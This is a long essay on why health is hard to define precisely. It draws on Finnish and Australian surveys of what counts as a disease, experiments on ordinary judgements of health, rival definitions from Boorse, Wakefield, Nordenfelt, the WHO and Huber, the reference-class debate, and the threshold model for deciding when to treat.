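# Why health is hard to define precisely, and what that shows about specifying values

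## What people agree on about health, and what a precise definition must settle

Health is the good that medicine aims to protect and restore. Hardly anyone doubts its value. People wish it for their children, and governments of very different kinds spend public money on it. Yet philosophers, doctors and economists have not agreed on what health is, how to measure it in one person, or how to add it up across many people. The disagreement matters outside philosophy because whether a condition counts as a disease can affect who gets treatment, what scientists study, which legal rights a patient has and where scarce money goes (Varga, Latham and Machery 2026, *Health and Disease*).

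### Sharing a value and specifying it

People share a value when each of them treats it as a reason. If two policies differ only in that one leaves people healthier, everyone who values health will prefer that one, without first having to define health. A specification states the value exactly enough that two people who apply it to the same case get the same answer. Parents can look after a sick child without one, but a health ministry needs one because hundreds of officials who never meet have to apply the same rule to thousands of cases, and patients will reasonably complain if the answer depends on which official handles their case.

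Having a concept also differs from having an account of its content. Someone has the concept of disease if she can use the word competently, for example by applying it to pneumonia but not to red hair, and by understanding a doctor who uses it. An account of the content explains what makes a condition a disease, and most competent speakers have never needed one. Varga and colleagues also distinguish a theory of health from a theory of the concept of health, and use water to explain the difference. A chemist who studies water says that it is H2O, while a psychologist who studies the concept of water says that people think of it as the stuff that fills the seas, falls as rain and quenches thirst. Philosophers of medicine often slide from one kind of theory to the other. Chemistry settles what water is, but whether biology settles what health is remains in dispute. Naturalists hold that biological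 fact settles who is healthy, while normativists hold that calling a condition a disease includes a judgement that it is bad.

That dispute depends on the difference between describing and evaluating. "His blood pressure is 150 over 95" describes a man, and "that is bad for him" evaluates his situation. "He is not healthy" could do either or both. In conversation nobody needs to know which, because the description and the evaluation nearly always go together. They diverge when someone has an unusual body and likes it, or has a very common ailment and hates it.

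Philosophers usually test an account of disease against clear cases. It must classify tuberculosis and cancer as diseases, but not pregnancy. According to Varga and colleagues, most of the current rival accounts get all the uncontroversial cases right, so these cases can't show which account is best. Anyone building a specification from what people already agree on faces the same problem, since several specifications will fit the agreed cases but give different answers about the rest. The only way to find out how many cases people disagree about is to ask them.

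### Which conditions people call diseases

*What is a disease?* (Tikkinen, Leinonen and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey posted in 2010 to 6,200 people in Finland: 3,000 laypeople, 1,500 doctors, 1,500 nurses and all 200 members of parliament. Of these, 3,280 (53%) replied. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each of 60 "states of being" is a disease, and how far they agreed that public tax revenue should pay for treating it.

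At least 80% of every group called 12 of the 60 conditions diseases, including breast cancer, pneumonia, malaria, schizophrenia and both kinds of diabetes. At least 80% of every group also agreed that five are not diseases: wrinkles, grief, smoking, homosexuality and ageing. On the other 43, at least one group fell short of that agreement. Ten conditions split every group, with at least a fifth calling them diseases and at least a fifth saying they were not: premenstrual syndrome, erectile dysfunction, infertility, menopause, malnutrition, lactose intolerance, age-related muscle loss, drug addiction, gambling addiction and the need for glasses. Doctors called more conditions diseases than the other groups did, but they disagreed among themselves about as much as everybody else, so a lack of medical knowledge doesn't seem to explain the disagreement.

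A small part of the agreement is an artefact of the design. The researchers excluded anyone who denied that heart attack, pneumonia or breast cancer is a disease, assuming that such a person had not understood the questions, so agreement on three of the 12 agreed diseases was guaranteed. But *Public, health professional and legislator perspectives on the concept of psychiatric disease* (Tikkinen, Rutanen and colleagues, 2019), which returned to the same questionnaires, reports that only 23 people were excluded.

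Across the 60 conditions, the share of people who called a condition a disease correlated at 0.96 with the share who wanted public money to treat it. Tikkinen and colleagues warn that the two questions stood side by side on the page, which may have pulled the answers together, and that Finland has a strong welfare state. We also can't tell from the correlation why the two judgments go together. Perhaps people first decide what is a disease and then conclude that the public should pay. Or perhaps "disease" already means, in part, a misfortune for which the sufferer deserves help. If so, whoever defines disease is also setting a rule about who is entitled to help. How people classify a condition can also affect the response they favor. For example, people who regard drug addiction as a disease tend to look to harm reduction and medical treatment, while those who regard it as a failure of self-control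 tend to look to abstinence and self-discipline.

The 2019 paper covers 20 conditions related to mental health and separates psychiatrists from other doctors. Using a lower threshold for agreement, at least 75% of every group considered schizophrenia and autism diseases, and at least 75% said grief and homosexuality were not. Respondents disagreed widely about six conditions: alcoholism, drug addiction, gambling addiction, insomnia, social anxiety disorder and work exhaustion. The share of psychiatrists who considered social anxiety disorder a disease was 45.5 percentage points higher than the share of laypeople who did.

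Tikkinen and colleagues also compare their Finnish results with a 1970s survey from Canada and the United Kingdom. In the earlier survey, 67% of general practitioners called depression a disease, compared with 94% of non-psychiatric doctors in Finland. Among secondary school students, 50% called schizophrenia a disease and 22% called depression one, compared with 90% and 75% of Finnish laypeople. The size of the change is uncertain because the countries differ and teenagers don't represent the general public. Still, schizophrenia seems to be a much clearer case of disease today than it was forty years earlier, so a specification based on one decade's clear cases may fit the next decade badly.

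Medical students don't agree either. Erueti, Glasziou and colleagues (2012), in *Do you think it's a disease?*, asked students at one Australian university whether each of 36 conditions is a disease, and 183 of the 190 present at the lectures answered. The students largely agreed that 16 of the conditions are diseases and that four are not. They divided over the remaining 16, with close to even splits on obesity, infertility, hay fever and alcoholism. Some answers depended on the name used. Nearly all the students (96%) called myalgic encephalomyelitis a disease, but only 75% said so of chronic fatigue syndrome, which the researchers had included as a less medical name for the same condition. For hypertension and high blood pressure, the figures were 60% and 48%. Some students may not have known that the first two names were meant as synonyms, but that explanation is less plausible for hypertension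 and high blood pressure.

A fractured skull was one of the four conditions that the students agreed were not diseases. Presumably none of them would call someone with a fractured skull healthy, but they were asked about the word "disease", which covers only some of the ways of being unhealthy. Surveys about disease are therefore an imperfect guide to what people think about health, and researchers have recently begun to study the ordinary concept of health more directly.

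### Whether health is more than the absence of disease

Much of this newer work is experimental philosophy, in which philosophers run surveys and experiments to find out how people use a concept. They often use vignettes, short invented stories in which they change one detail at a time.

Reuter, Latham and Varga (2025), in *Concept(s) of Health*, first looked at how the use of "healthy" has changed. In historical American English, the nouns that most often follow it are mainly words for people. On the web in 2017, they were words like "lifestyle", "eating" and "diet", which began to rise around 1980. The team then asked 24 people for three characteristic features of being unhealthy. Twenty named habits such as smoking or poor diet, and three named something directly related to disease. Another 24 people did the same for "sick", and none mentioned lifestyle.

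Critics of older surveys had objected that people asked what makes a person healthy may simply list the causes of health. The vignettes were meant to test this. They describe Erica, who for six months has had no disease and no symptoms. When she also exercised, slept and ate well and did not smoke, people rated the statement that she was healthy at 6.50 out of 7 on average. When she did the opposite, the average fell to 3.35. It rose only to 3.57 when her doctor had monitored her throughout and found every test normal, and to 3.65 when her genes guaranteed that her habits would never harm her.

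The drop from 6.50 is large and appeared despite every change to the story, but the averages are only a little below the scale's midpoint of 4. This looks more like reluctance to call Erica healthy than a firm belief that she is unhealthy. Across the five versions with bad habits, 140 of 252 people rated her on the unhealthy side, 49 chose the midpoint, and 62, about a quarter, still called her healthy.

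Willemsen, Reuter and Varga (2025), in *What does it mean to be healthy?*, instead showed people the sentence "Alex is healthy" followed by a second sentence, and asked them to rate on a scale from 1 to 9 whether the two contradict each other. "Alex has a disease" averaged 6.45. "Alex is not active, nor does Alex eat well" averaged 5.33, but that wasn't a typical answer, because people split into two groups of similar size, one that saw a contradiction and one that saw none.

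Context also shifted the answers. People infer more about diet and exercise when one personal trainer tells another that a client is healthy, and more about the absence of disease when one doctor tells another that a patient is healthy. In a follow-up using the contradiction test, the shift only just reached statistical significance, so there is better evidence that context changes what people infer than that it changes what the word means.

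The two 2025 papers are more compatible than their headlines suggest. Many people think that having a disease rules out being healthy, and many think that being free of disease does not guarantee health. An earlier experiment by Varga and Latham is harder to reconcile with these findings, because participants judged someone with a well-managed disease and an active life to be healthier than a sedentary person with no disease.

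A specification has to settle whether exercise is part of health or only a cause of it. If a campaign gets people jogging but nobody lives longer or feels better for it, the campaign has improved health in the first case but not in the second.

### Frequency, harm and blame

Experimenters have also tested whether judgements that seem purely descriptive contain evaluations. Early results suggested that few do. In *The Folk Concept of Disease* (2023), Edouard Machery varied whether a condition was typical, whether it involved a dysfunction (the failure of a body part or mental process to do what it normally does for the organism) and whether people disliked it. He tentatively concluded that value judgements don't seem to affect what people call a disease.

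The results for mental conditions were different. Varga and Latham (2024), in *What is mental health and disorder?*, told 347 people about Katie, who can make only fast, intuitive decisions and almost never manages to deliberate. Her impairment was the same in every version, but the experimenters varied its origin, whether her decisions turned out well, whether she minded, and whether her society approved. On a seven-point scale, people rated Katie's health at 5.30 when her decisions turned out well and 3.74 when they turned out badly. They rated it at 4.91 when she was content with her condition and 4.13 when she was not. Her society's opinion made no significant difference.

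More surprisingly, the rating of Katie's decision-making as dysfunctional rose from 3.70 to 5.43 when her life went badly, even though dysfunction was supposed to be the factual part. Varga and Latham allow that people may be making a factual inference, taking a good outcome as a sign that the mechanism contributes to survival after all. That might explain the effect of outcomes, but it is harder to see how it would explain the effect of Katie's own feelings.

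"Normal" is a similar case. *Normality and the Ordinary Concept of Disease* found in two experiments that both how common a condition was and how good or bad it was affected whether people called it a disease. The effect of frequency disappeared once the analysis controlled for people's judgements of the condition's normality. In the second experiment, telling people whether the condition was normal had a much larger effect than telling them how many people had it. This fits the philosopher Joshua Knobe's theory, the subject of a January 2026 lecture announced by Bauer (2026), that when people call something normal, they mix judgements of how frequent and how good it is. If Knobe is right, a definition of health as normal functioning stays ambiguous until its author says whether "normal" means frequent or good.

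People judge a man to be less healthy when they are told he is evil, an effect that almost nobody would defend. In Varga, Latham and Machery's *They Had It Coming!*, an undated draft, 387 people read about a 45-year-old man with either erectile problems or anxiety. They rated his health at 3.85 out of 7 when the story described him as morally ordinary, 3.77 as a saint, and 2.51 as evil. They even rated the affected system of his body or mind as less healthy when he was evil. Explaining the mechanism behind the symptoms did not reduce the effect. The participants were members of the public recruited online, so doctors might answer differently.

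Naturalists and normativists would probably agree that a patient's wickedness has no bearing on how ill he is. If so, a good specification should leave out at least one influence on ordinary judgements, the patient's character, and nobody can write it just by averaging what people say. Someone has to decide which influences belong, and after excluding character must still decide about frequency, harm, the patient's own attitude and lifestyle. In their 2026 book, Varga and colleagues insist that the evidence does not show people to be hopelessly confused about health, and they reject proposals to abandon the concept. That seems right, because the judgements follow regular patterns, although a health authority needs more than regularity.

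### Three programmes

Suppose a health authority can afford one of three equally costly programmes. Programme A relieves 350 people of a skin disease for one year. Programme B gives 30 people with cancer two more years of life each. Programme C saves one newborn, who then lives 80 healthy years. Which programme produces the most health?

Simple counting gives three different answers. A helps the most people, 350 against 30 and 1. B has the most people who live longer, 30 against 1 and none. C adds the most years of life, 80 against 60 and none. People care about all of these things, and none of them is obviously the amount of health. The authority could find out more, for instance how badly the skin itches or how the cancer patients feel during their extra years, but it would still need a rule for turning what it learns into amounts. Before the question has an answer, somebody has to decide:

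- whether the skin disease is a loss of health at all, and what makes it one: the itching, the failure of the skin to do its work, or the patients' dislike of how they look;
- how severe it must be to count, since some of the 350 will have little more than a dry patch on one elbow;
- how much worse a year with the skin disease is than a year without it, on a scale that can also hold a year with cancer, and whether patients or the general public should fix the number;
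- whether B's two extra years count in full, given that the people who live them still have cancer;
- whether a year decades from now counts for as much as a year that starts today, which matters most for C;
- whether one long life is worth the same as equally many years spread over many people, and whether enough small benefits can ever add up to more than a life.

With a complete set of answers, the authority would know which programme produces the most health, but not yet which one to fund. Someone could accept that C produces the most health and still choose B, because the cancer patients are already ill and are asking for help now.

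## Choosing a definition of health

The health authority first had to decide what, if anything, makes the skin disease a loss of health. A definition of health answers that question for every condition. Philosophers of medicine still argue over the definitions developed by Christopher Boorse, a naturalist; Lennart Nordenfelt, a normativist; and Jerome Wakefield, who holds a hybrid view on which a disease requires both a biological fact and a value judgement. The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, wrote another into its constitution, and a group led by the Dutch doctor Machteld Huber later proposed a replacement for that definition.

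Philosophers in this debate usually use "disease" broadly, to include injuries and disabilities as well as infections and cancers. In this sense, a fractured skull is a disease, although Australian medical students refused to call it one.

### Five definitions

Boorse has argued since the 1970s that health is normal functioning. Maung (2018), in *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?*, sets out Boorse's conditions. Boorse compares a person with a reference class, which is people of the same sex and age group. Each part of the body or mind has a normal function, which is what it typically contributes, within the class, to the individual's survival and reproduction. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping is how hearts keep people alive. Someone is healthy if every part is ready to perform its functions at least as efficiently as is typical for the class. A disease is an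 internal state that reduces some function below that level.

This definition is attractive because disapproving of a person isn't enough to make him count as ill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* describes how the American doctor Samuel Cartwright diagnosed slaves who tried to escape with a disease he called drapetomania, and how Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia". On Boorse's definition, Cartwright would have had to show that some part of the slave's mind was failing to do its normal work, whatever slave owners thought of running away.

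Boorse claims to avoid the question of whether a condition is bad, but he reserves the word "illness" for diseases undesirable enough to warrant treatment. Wren-Lewis and Alexandrova (2021), in *Mental Health Without Well-being*, object that this only postpones the value judgement, and that people who use the concept of mental health mostly want guidance about what to diagnose, manage and prevent. They also doubt that anyone can list the normal functions of the mind. In 1976 Boorse suggested using those described by psychoanalysis, with the id as a reservoir of motivation, the ego as the instrument of reasoning and the superego as a device of socialisation. American psychiatry soon removed those categories from its diagnostic manual, and Wren-Lewis and Alexandrova know of nobody who has offered a replacement.

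Wakefield defines a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. A mechanism inside the person must be unable to perform its natural function, and this must harm the person, not just other people, by the standards of his or her culture. For Wakefield, a mechanism's natural function is the effect that explains, through natural selection, why people have that mechanism.

Wakefield's two conditions exclude both harmless oddities of the body and misfortunes that have nothing to do with medicine. People can be worse off for being poor, ugly or humourless, and a definition based on harm alone has trouble explaining why they are not ill. But the harm condition raises the question of whose standards to use. If harm is judged by local standards, a person could acquire or lose a disorder by moving abroad. The dysfunction condition is hard to apply when nobody knows the relevant evolutionary history. Biologists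 disagree, for example, about whether menopause evolved because it lets women put more effort into the children they already have, or is a side effect of high fertility in youth or of people living longer than they used to. In the experiment about Katie's intuitive decisions, people also seemed to infer dysfunction partly from how badly her life was going. If people do this generally, the two conditions are less separate in practice than Wakefield needs them to be.

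Nordenfelt defines health by what the whole person can do. He considers someone completely healthy if, in standard circumstances, they can reach all their vital goals, meaning those necessary and jointly sufficient for minimal happiness. He defines a disease as a state or process involving at least one organ that tends to reduce this ability, even if the organ is working normally.

This definition explains better than Boorse's why people mind being ill. A pianist with a stiff finger has lost something that most people with a stiff finger have not. The definition also requires value judgments about which goals are vital, how much happiness is minimal, and which circumstances are standard. Critics consider it too permissive, because many problems that nobody takes to a doctor can keep a person from a vital goal. A less obvious difficulty is that vital goals can change. If a man who can no longer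 walk becomes content with a life without walking, he seems to have become healthier without any change in his legs. That may be the right conclusion, but it would be awkward for an authority deciding whether to pay for his physiotherapy.

The WHO's 1948 constitution defines health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being" and adds that the absence of disease or infirmity is not enough. This gives a health ministry a reason to care about bad housing and loneliness before they make anyone ill. But the definition leaves open what well-being consists of, which is a question about values. The word "complete" makes that question more pressing, because few people have ever been completely well in all three respects. The WHO's later definition of mental health is nearly as demanding. It requires people to realise their potential, cope with the normal stresses of life, work productively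 and contribute to their community. Wren-Lewis and Alexandrova point out that these norms are distinctly modern and that World Bank economists played a large part in drafting them.

Boorse rejects all positive definitions of this kind. He argues that nobody can finish becoming fit or happy in the way a doctor can finish curing a disease. The positive goals also conflict, since training as a sprinter is not the way to become a marathon runner. And he thinks it is dangerous to use the same word for freedom from disease, which is a neutral notion, and for an ideal of what a human being should be. Wren-Lewis and Alexandrova accept most of this but think it counts only against ambitious definitions. They propose a more modest positive definition, in which mental health consists of the psychological preconditions for pursuing any conception of a good life.

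In *How should we define health?*, Huber and colleagues (2011) proposed describing health as the ability to adapt and to manage one's own life when social, physical and emotional challenges arise. They objected that the WHO's definition would leave most people unhealthy most of the time, and that it suits a world of infections better than one in which people live for decades with diabetes or heart disease. Under their proposal, a diabetic who manages her own life well is healthy, or close to it. But somebody has to decide what counts as adapting well. A tenant who has learned to live with a damp flat has adapted, and her landlord would benefit if that were enough to call her healthy.

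### Four cases

All five definitions agree that someone in the middle of a heart attack is not healthy. The cases below are less clear.

| Case | Boorse | Wakefield | Nordenfelt | WHO | Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility in someone who wants no children | Diseased | Disordered, if the culture counts it as a harm | Healthy | Unhealthy, if infertility counts as a disease or infirmity | Healthy |
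| Congenital deafness | Diseased | Disordered, if the culture counts it as a harm | Depends on the person's goals and on what circumstances are standard | Unhealthy, if deafness counts as an infirmity | Healthy, if the person manages well |
| Tooth decay where nearly everyone has it | Healthy on the basic conditions, diseased if an extra clause applies | Disordered | Depends on the pain and on how many teeth are gone | Unhealthy | Healthy, while people cope |
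| A silent tumour in a fit person | Diseased | Not disordered yet, unless risk counts as harm | Healthy for now, but with a disease | Unhealthy | Healthy for now |

Maung gives the verdicts on infertility under Boorse's, Wakefield's and Nordenfelt's definitions. The other verdicts come from applying each definition's conditions to the case, and defenders of the definitions might dispute some of them.

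On Boorse's definition, an infertile person has a disease whether or not they want children. Maung notes that the same is true of a woman on the pill or a man who has chosen a vasectomy. Boorse can answer that they have no illness, because nothing about their condition is undesirable, but a clinic that counted them as sick would have misunderstood its job. On Nordenfelt's definition, being unable to have children doesn't make a person less healthy if their vital goals don't include having them. Whether that person has a disease depends on how the definition is worded. Maung quotes Nordenfelt as defining a disease by its tendency to reduce the health of the person who has it. Amoretti and Lalumera (2021), in *Wherein is the concept of disease normative?*, summarise him as counting any type of internal condition that makes people ill in most instances. On the second version, the person who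 wants no children is perfectly healthy but has a disease.

Maung's main point is that infertility is several conditions. All three philosophers' definitions count most cases of blocked tubes and missing ovulation as diseases. They differ on the loss of fertility with age. Boorse's definition counts it as normal because it is typical for a woman's age group, while Nordenfelt's can count it as a disease and Wakefield's plausibly does. Some couples cannot conceive together even though each partner could conceive with somebody else. Only Nordenfelt's definition can count this as a disease, because Boorse's and Wakefield's require a fault inside one person.

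Deafness raises the same issue of where the problem lies. Many deaf people who grew up signing regard themselves as members of a linguistic minority. Under Wakefield's test, their deafness may not count as harmful by the standards of their own community, but it does by those of the hearing majority. On Nordenfelt's account, a deaf person may be able to reach every vital goal if standard circumstances include neighbours who can sign. Amoretti and Lalumera discuss the philosopher Rachel Cooper's similar case of a wheelchair user in a town without ramps. Cooper argues that whether we locate the problem in the person or in the town depends partly on which changes to the town we think reasonable. A naturalist can answer that the person's legs work below typical efficiency with or without ramps, but this shows only that there is a dysfunction, not that the dysfunction is what needs fixing.

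Tooth decay causes trouble for Boorse because he measures normality by what is typical, so if nearly everyone's teeth are rotting, rotting teeth are normal. He saw the problem, and in a 1976 version of his definition, which Wren-Lewis and Alexandrova quote, a typical condition still counts as a disease if its causes are mainly environmental. This makes tooth decay a disease, but it requires separating the effects of an environment from the nature of the species, which is hard because every human body develops in some environment. Critics suspect that this requires a judgement about which environments are good for people. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has proposed a way to identify normal environments without that judgement, and the matter is still in dispute. Wakefield has less trouble with tooth decay, because the number of people with bad teeth today doesn't change what teeth evolved to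 do.

The disagreement about the tumour is mostly about when it becomes a disease. Boorse treats a cell as a part with its own functions, so on his account cells that divide out of control are diseased long before anyone notices. Wakefield's definition requires harm, and the tumour hasn't caused any yet. An official who counted the risk of future harm as present harm would reach the same answer as Boorse, but would then have to say how large a risk must be to count.

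Each "if" and "depends" in the table marks a decision that the definition leaves to whoever applies it, and two officials who decide differently will give different answers about the same patient. Boorse's definition leaves the fewest such decisions, partly because it ignores the patient's wishes and circumstances. But those wishes and circumstances are much of the reason people disagree about infertility and deafness.

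### Why compare by age and sex?

Even Boorse's verdicts are only as definite as his reference classes. In *What is it to be healthy?*, Kingma (2007) accepts that he needs such classes but asks what justifies the ones he uses. A level of testosterone that is normal in a man is generally a sign of disease in a woman, and a theory that compared everyone with the whole species would miss this. But if heavy drinkers formed a class of their own, their damaged livers would be typical for the class and they would all count as healthy. Boorse can't rule out that class by saying that heavy drinkers have a liver disease, because he would be using the distinction between health and disease to set up a theory that is supposed to explain it.

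Boorse describes a proper reference class as a natural class of organisms that share a uniform functional design. Kingma tries each word in turn:

- *Natural* might mean occurring in nature, but so do groups of people with the same disease. It might mean common, but short-sightedness is common and queen bees are rare, and queens surely need a class of their own. If it means a natural kind, a grouping that exists independently of human interests, then people with Down's syndrome seem to qualify as well as men do.
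- *Uniform* doesn't help, because people with the same genetic syndrome can resemble each other closely enough for doctors to recognise it at a glance.
- *Design* might mean whatever is in the genes, but Huntington's disease is in the genes. It might mean whatever natural selection maintains, but selection also maintains sickle-cell anaemia, and Boorse in any case denies that evolution is relevant to physiological function.

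She then imagines a rival theory, XST, which is identical to Boorse's except that it also sorts people by sexual orientation. On Boorse's theory, homosexuality is a disease because it interferes with the reproductive functioning typical of men. (Boorse accepts this, but denies that it makes homosexuality bad or in need of treatment.) On XST, homosexual men are typical of their class and so healthy. Kingma argues that no biological fact determines which theory is right. She concludes that choosing the classes is a value judgment, and that Boorse's theory is free of values only after that choice has been made.

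Boorse has several replies. He argues that choosing a concept for a purpose doesn't put values into the concept, a reply Kingma anticipates from his earlier work. A builder may prefer wood to concrete, but "wood" remains a descriptive word. In 2014 he added a comparison with the word "mare". Suppose one theory defines a mare as an adult female horse and another as an adult female mammal. Only the second counts an adult female pig as a mare, and we decide between them by looking at how people use the word, without consulting our values. Boorse says we can likewise look at how doctors use "disease", and we will find that they compare people by age and sex. He also says that few ways of grouping people could be more biologically natural.

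The appeal to nature doesn't answer the question. Broadbent (2017), in *Health as a Secondary Property*, grants that the class is natural enough but points out that Kingma is asking why this natural class, among many others, should determine who is healthy. The comparison with mares is better, but Werkhoven (2020), in *Health and Reference Classes*, finds two faults in it even though he sides with Boorse. First, knowing English is enough to tell you that a pig is not a mare, but not whether short-sightedness is a disease. Second, if doctors' usage fits Boorse's theory, Kingma can say that the theory has captured doctors' values.

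The claim about usage is also wrong in at least one important case. Osteoporosis is a disease of fragile bones, and bones normally thin with age. If doctors followed Boorse, they would compare an 80-year-old man with other men of about 80. *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture* (Binney, 2022) reports that they instead compare elderly patients with young adults, and elderly men with young women, because they want the diagnosis to reflect the patient's risk of breaking a bone. *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024) argues that doctors who diagnose low bone density in children also adjust the comparison based on what they already believe about health and disease.

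Werkhoven's own arguments are better. He answers the charge of circularity by separating what a definition means from what justifies it. A philosopher may use clear cases of disease to choose between theories, as in every other part of philosophy, so long as the chosen definition doesn't contain the word "disease". He answers the charge that values determine what counts as a disease by observing that people have welcomed real diseases (cowpox protects against smallpox) and that they dislike many things, such as being short, without calling them diseases. He also offers a rule for choosing reference classes. If it makes sense to ask whether a condition is a disease, the condition can't define a reference class, because we have to compare people who have it with people who don't. The rule would exclude sexual orientation, short-sightedness and heavy drinking but keep sex, since it is odd to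 ask whether being female is a disease.

The rule works less well for age. Werkhoven admits that one can, in a sense, ask whether being a certain age is unhealthy. Every group in the Finnish survey split over menopause and age-related muscle loss, so people evidently find those questions sensible. If they are, the rule requires comparing old people with young ones, as doctors do for bones, and the result is no longer Boorse's theory.

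So Boorse hasn't shown that biology picks out his reference classes. Kingma hasn't quite shown that values must pick them out either, because simplicity, a good fit with clear cases, or some fact about human thinking might explain the choice without any appeal to what is good or bad. But in the case of osteoporosis, we know doctors chose as they did because fractures are bad for people.

### Values behind the definition

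Values can guide the choice of reference classes without making "disease" mean something bad. Amoretti and Lalumera base a middle position on this distinction. They call a concept strongly normative if its definition contains an evaluative term such as "harm" or "happiness", as Wakefield's and Nordenfelt's definitions do. A concept is weakly normative if its definition contains no such term but values help decide how to apply it, for instance which reference class to use or how far below average is too far.

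Amoretti and Lalumera argue that weak normativity is common in science and does no damage. Their best example is the underlying cause of death, which the WHO defines as the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death. Under the WHO's rules, doctors should choose this cause with prevention and treatment in mind, even though the definition sounds purely factual. When the evidence fits both AIDS and another condition, for example, they should record AIDS because that helps to control infection. If disease is value-laden only in this way, it is no more so than many concepts that nobody hesitates to call scientific. Amoretti and Lalumera therefore propose calling the position "value-conscious naturalism" rather than a kind of normativism.

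They anticipate the complaint that this is only a new label, but the distinction makes a practical difference to anyone writing a specification. Suppose a man has moderately high blood pressure and feels fine. On a strongly normative definition he has no disease, because nothing about his life is going badly. On a weakly normative one he may well have a disease, because trials show that people like him do better on average with treatment. The weakly normative judgement is about a whole population, so an expert committee can make it once, and an official can then classify the man from his blood pressure without asking how he feels about his life. Strongly normative definitions require a fresh judgement about each person, or at least each culture, and two officials will find it harder to agree. The disadvantage of settling values in advance is that people who later read the diagnosis may take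 it for a plain fact.

Broadbent observes that naturalists usually claim both that facts about health are objective, meaning that they don't depend on what anyone thinks, and that these facts are free of values. Normativists usually deny both claims. But the claims are independent. Someone who believes in objective moral truths can hold that health is objective and full of values, a view William Stempsey has defended. Broadbent's middle position explores the remaining combination, on which health is free of values but not objective.

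Broadbent suggests that health is like colour. Light has a wavelength whether or not anyone is looking, but it has a colour only because human eyes respond to it in a certain way. Infra-red light has no colour, although it differs from red light only in wavelength. Philosophers call colour a secondary property, which consists partly in how things are and partly in how observers respond to them. Nobody chooses to see tomatoes as red, and we don't see them as red because we approve of them. In his view, bodies really do function at certain levels compared with others of their age and sex, and humans naturally respond to this comparison by judging people healthy or unhealthy.

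This gives Broadbent an answer to Kingma. Evolution may have made humans pay attention to age and sex, even though nothing in biology makes them the right classes. Parents who worried that a newborn couldn't walk would waste effort, and so would people who tried to restore an old man's sprint. A creature that compared individuals with others of the same age would waste less. Broadbent calls this a sketch and warns that evolutionary stories of this kind are easy to invent.

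If being healthy means being disposed to produce a certain response in human observers, we also have to decide which responses count. In the experiments on ordinary judgement, people rated a man as less healthy after learning that he was evil. Broadbent would presumably discard that response, as we discard the judgement of someone who looks at a tomato under green light. We know which lighting is misleading because we know a good deal about eyes. Nobody has a comparable theory of how people judge health, and until someone does, whoever decides which responses to discard may have to rely on views about what health ought to include.

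### Grounding health in social justice

Some philosophers think we should openly choose the values behind a definition of health. In *Medicalization, "Normal Function," and the Definition of Health* (2014), Quill Kukla wants a concept of health that can serve social justice. Kukla proposes that a condition counts as a health condition if, given a society's resources, having medicine play a substantial part in understanding, managing or relieving it would be best for collective well-being. Being healthy then means being relatively free of such conditions.

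One advantage of Kukla's definition is that it can explain what is distinctively medical about disease, which purely evaluative definitions often fail to do. The bioethicist John Harris, for example, proposed that a disorder is a harmful condition that emergency room staff would be negligent not to remedy if they could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, taken literally, this would oblige staff to teach immigrants the local language. Kukla can reply that language schools do that better. Kukla's definition also suits cases such as deafness, because it lets people ask whether deaf children gain more from surgeons, from schools that teach in sign language, or from both.

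A naturalist will think that Kukla's proposal gets the order of explanation wrong. Walter Veit, a philosopher of biology, is one of those who hold that biology itself can supply the standards for how well an organism is doing, whatever a society would like those standards to be. On that view, medicine ought to deal with cancer because cancer is a disease, whereas on Kukla's proposal cancer is a health condition because medicine ought to deal with it. So on Kukla's proposal, if a country became so poor that its doctors could do nothing useful about a fatal cancer, the cancer might stop being a health condition there, even though it killed as many people as before. Kukla could answer that medicine's work also includes understanding a disease and easing pain, which would nearly always be worth doing. That answer deals with most realistic examples, but it still makes cancer's status as a health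 condition depend on what medicine ought to do.

The more serious difficulty is that Kukla's approach makes it harder to use differences in health as evidence of injustice. People who complain that the poor are sicker than the rich think they are reporting a fact that shows something unjust about the society. They need to know who is sick before they can say what justice requires. If what counts as sickness depends on which arrangement would be best for everyone, they have to settle much of the political argument before they can present their evidence for it. Defenders of Kukla's approach can reply that the supposedly neutral alternative has a poor record, since doctors have often presented prejudice as biology. But a naturalist can describe the same episodes, including Cartwright's diagnosis, as failures to follow the biology, and conclude that the remedy is better science.

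Maung would avoid the dispute by not using the word "disease" in contested cases. Following the philosopher Marc Ereshefsky, he suggests that we describe a person's state, including their social circumstances, and then argue openly about whether that state is undesirable and what to do about it. This seems sensible for deciding whether to fund fertility treatment, because the dispute was really about the harms of unwanted childlessness. It is less helpful to an authority that has to compare fertility treatment with cancer care, because a description and a list of harms for each don't give it amounts of health to compare.

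## Drawing the line between healthy and ill

An authority that had chosen one of these definitions would still not know how many of programme A's 350 patients have a disease. Skin ranges gradually from slightly dry to cracked to raw, and blood pressure, bone density and body fat vary just as gradually. Boorse's definition counts functioning below the typical level as disease, but doesn't specify how far below it must be. Wakefield's requires harm but sets no minimum, and even a faint itch is a harm.

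Calling the lowest 2.5% of each reference class abnormal, much as laboratories do with many blood tests, gives a precise threshold but fixes in advance the share of people who count as ill. If everyone's lungs improved, 2.5% of people would still fall below the line. A better rule has to take into account what depends on the classification. *Rational decision making in medicine* points out that doctors must decide whether or not to act on evidence that comes in degrees.

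### When to treat

*How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a patient with a sore throat who may have a streptococcal infection. An antibiotic will help her if she has the infection, but if she doesn't, it exposes her to side effects for nothing. Let p be the chance that she has it. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who is ill, meaning how much better she does with the drug than without it. Let H be the harm of treating someone who is well, meaning how much worse she does with the drug than without it.

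Treatment then brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × H. It is worth giving when the gain is larger:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Adding p × H to both sides gives p × (H + B) > H, and therefore

p > H / (H + B)

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H) in *The threshold model revisited*. This gives the same number and makes it easier to see that only the ratio of benefit to harm matters. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. Out of 100 patients who each have a 10% chance of infection, ten gain nine units each and ninety lose one unit each, so the gains and losses cancel. If the benefit is only four times the harm, the threshold rises to 20%.

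Two doctors can therefore agree that a patient has a 15% chance of infection and still disagree about the prescription, because one puts the ratio at nine and the other at four. A throat swab would change that probability, and a large trial would measure how often the drug causes diarrhoea, but neither would show how many days of diarrhoea are as bad as a day of sore throat. The cut-off depends on a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is, even when nobody has stated that judgement.

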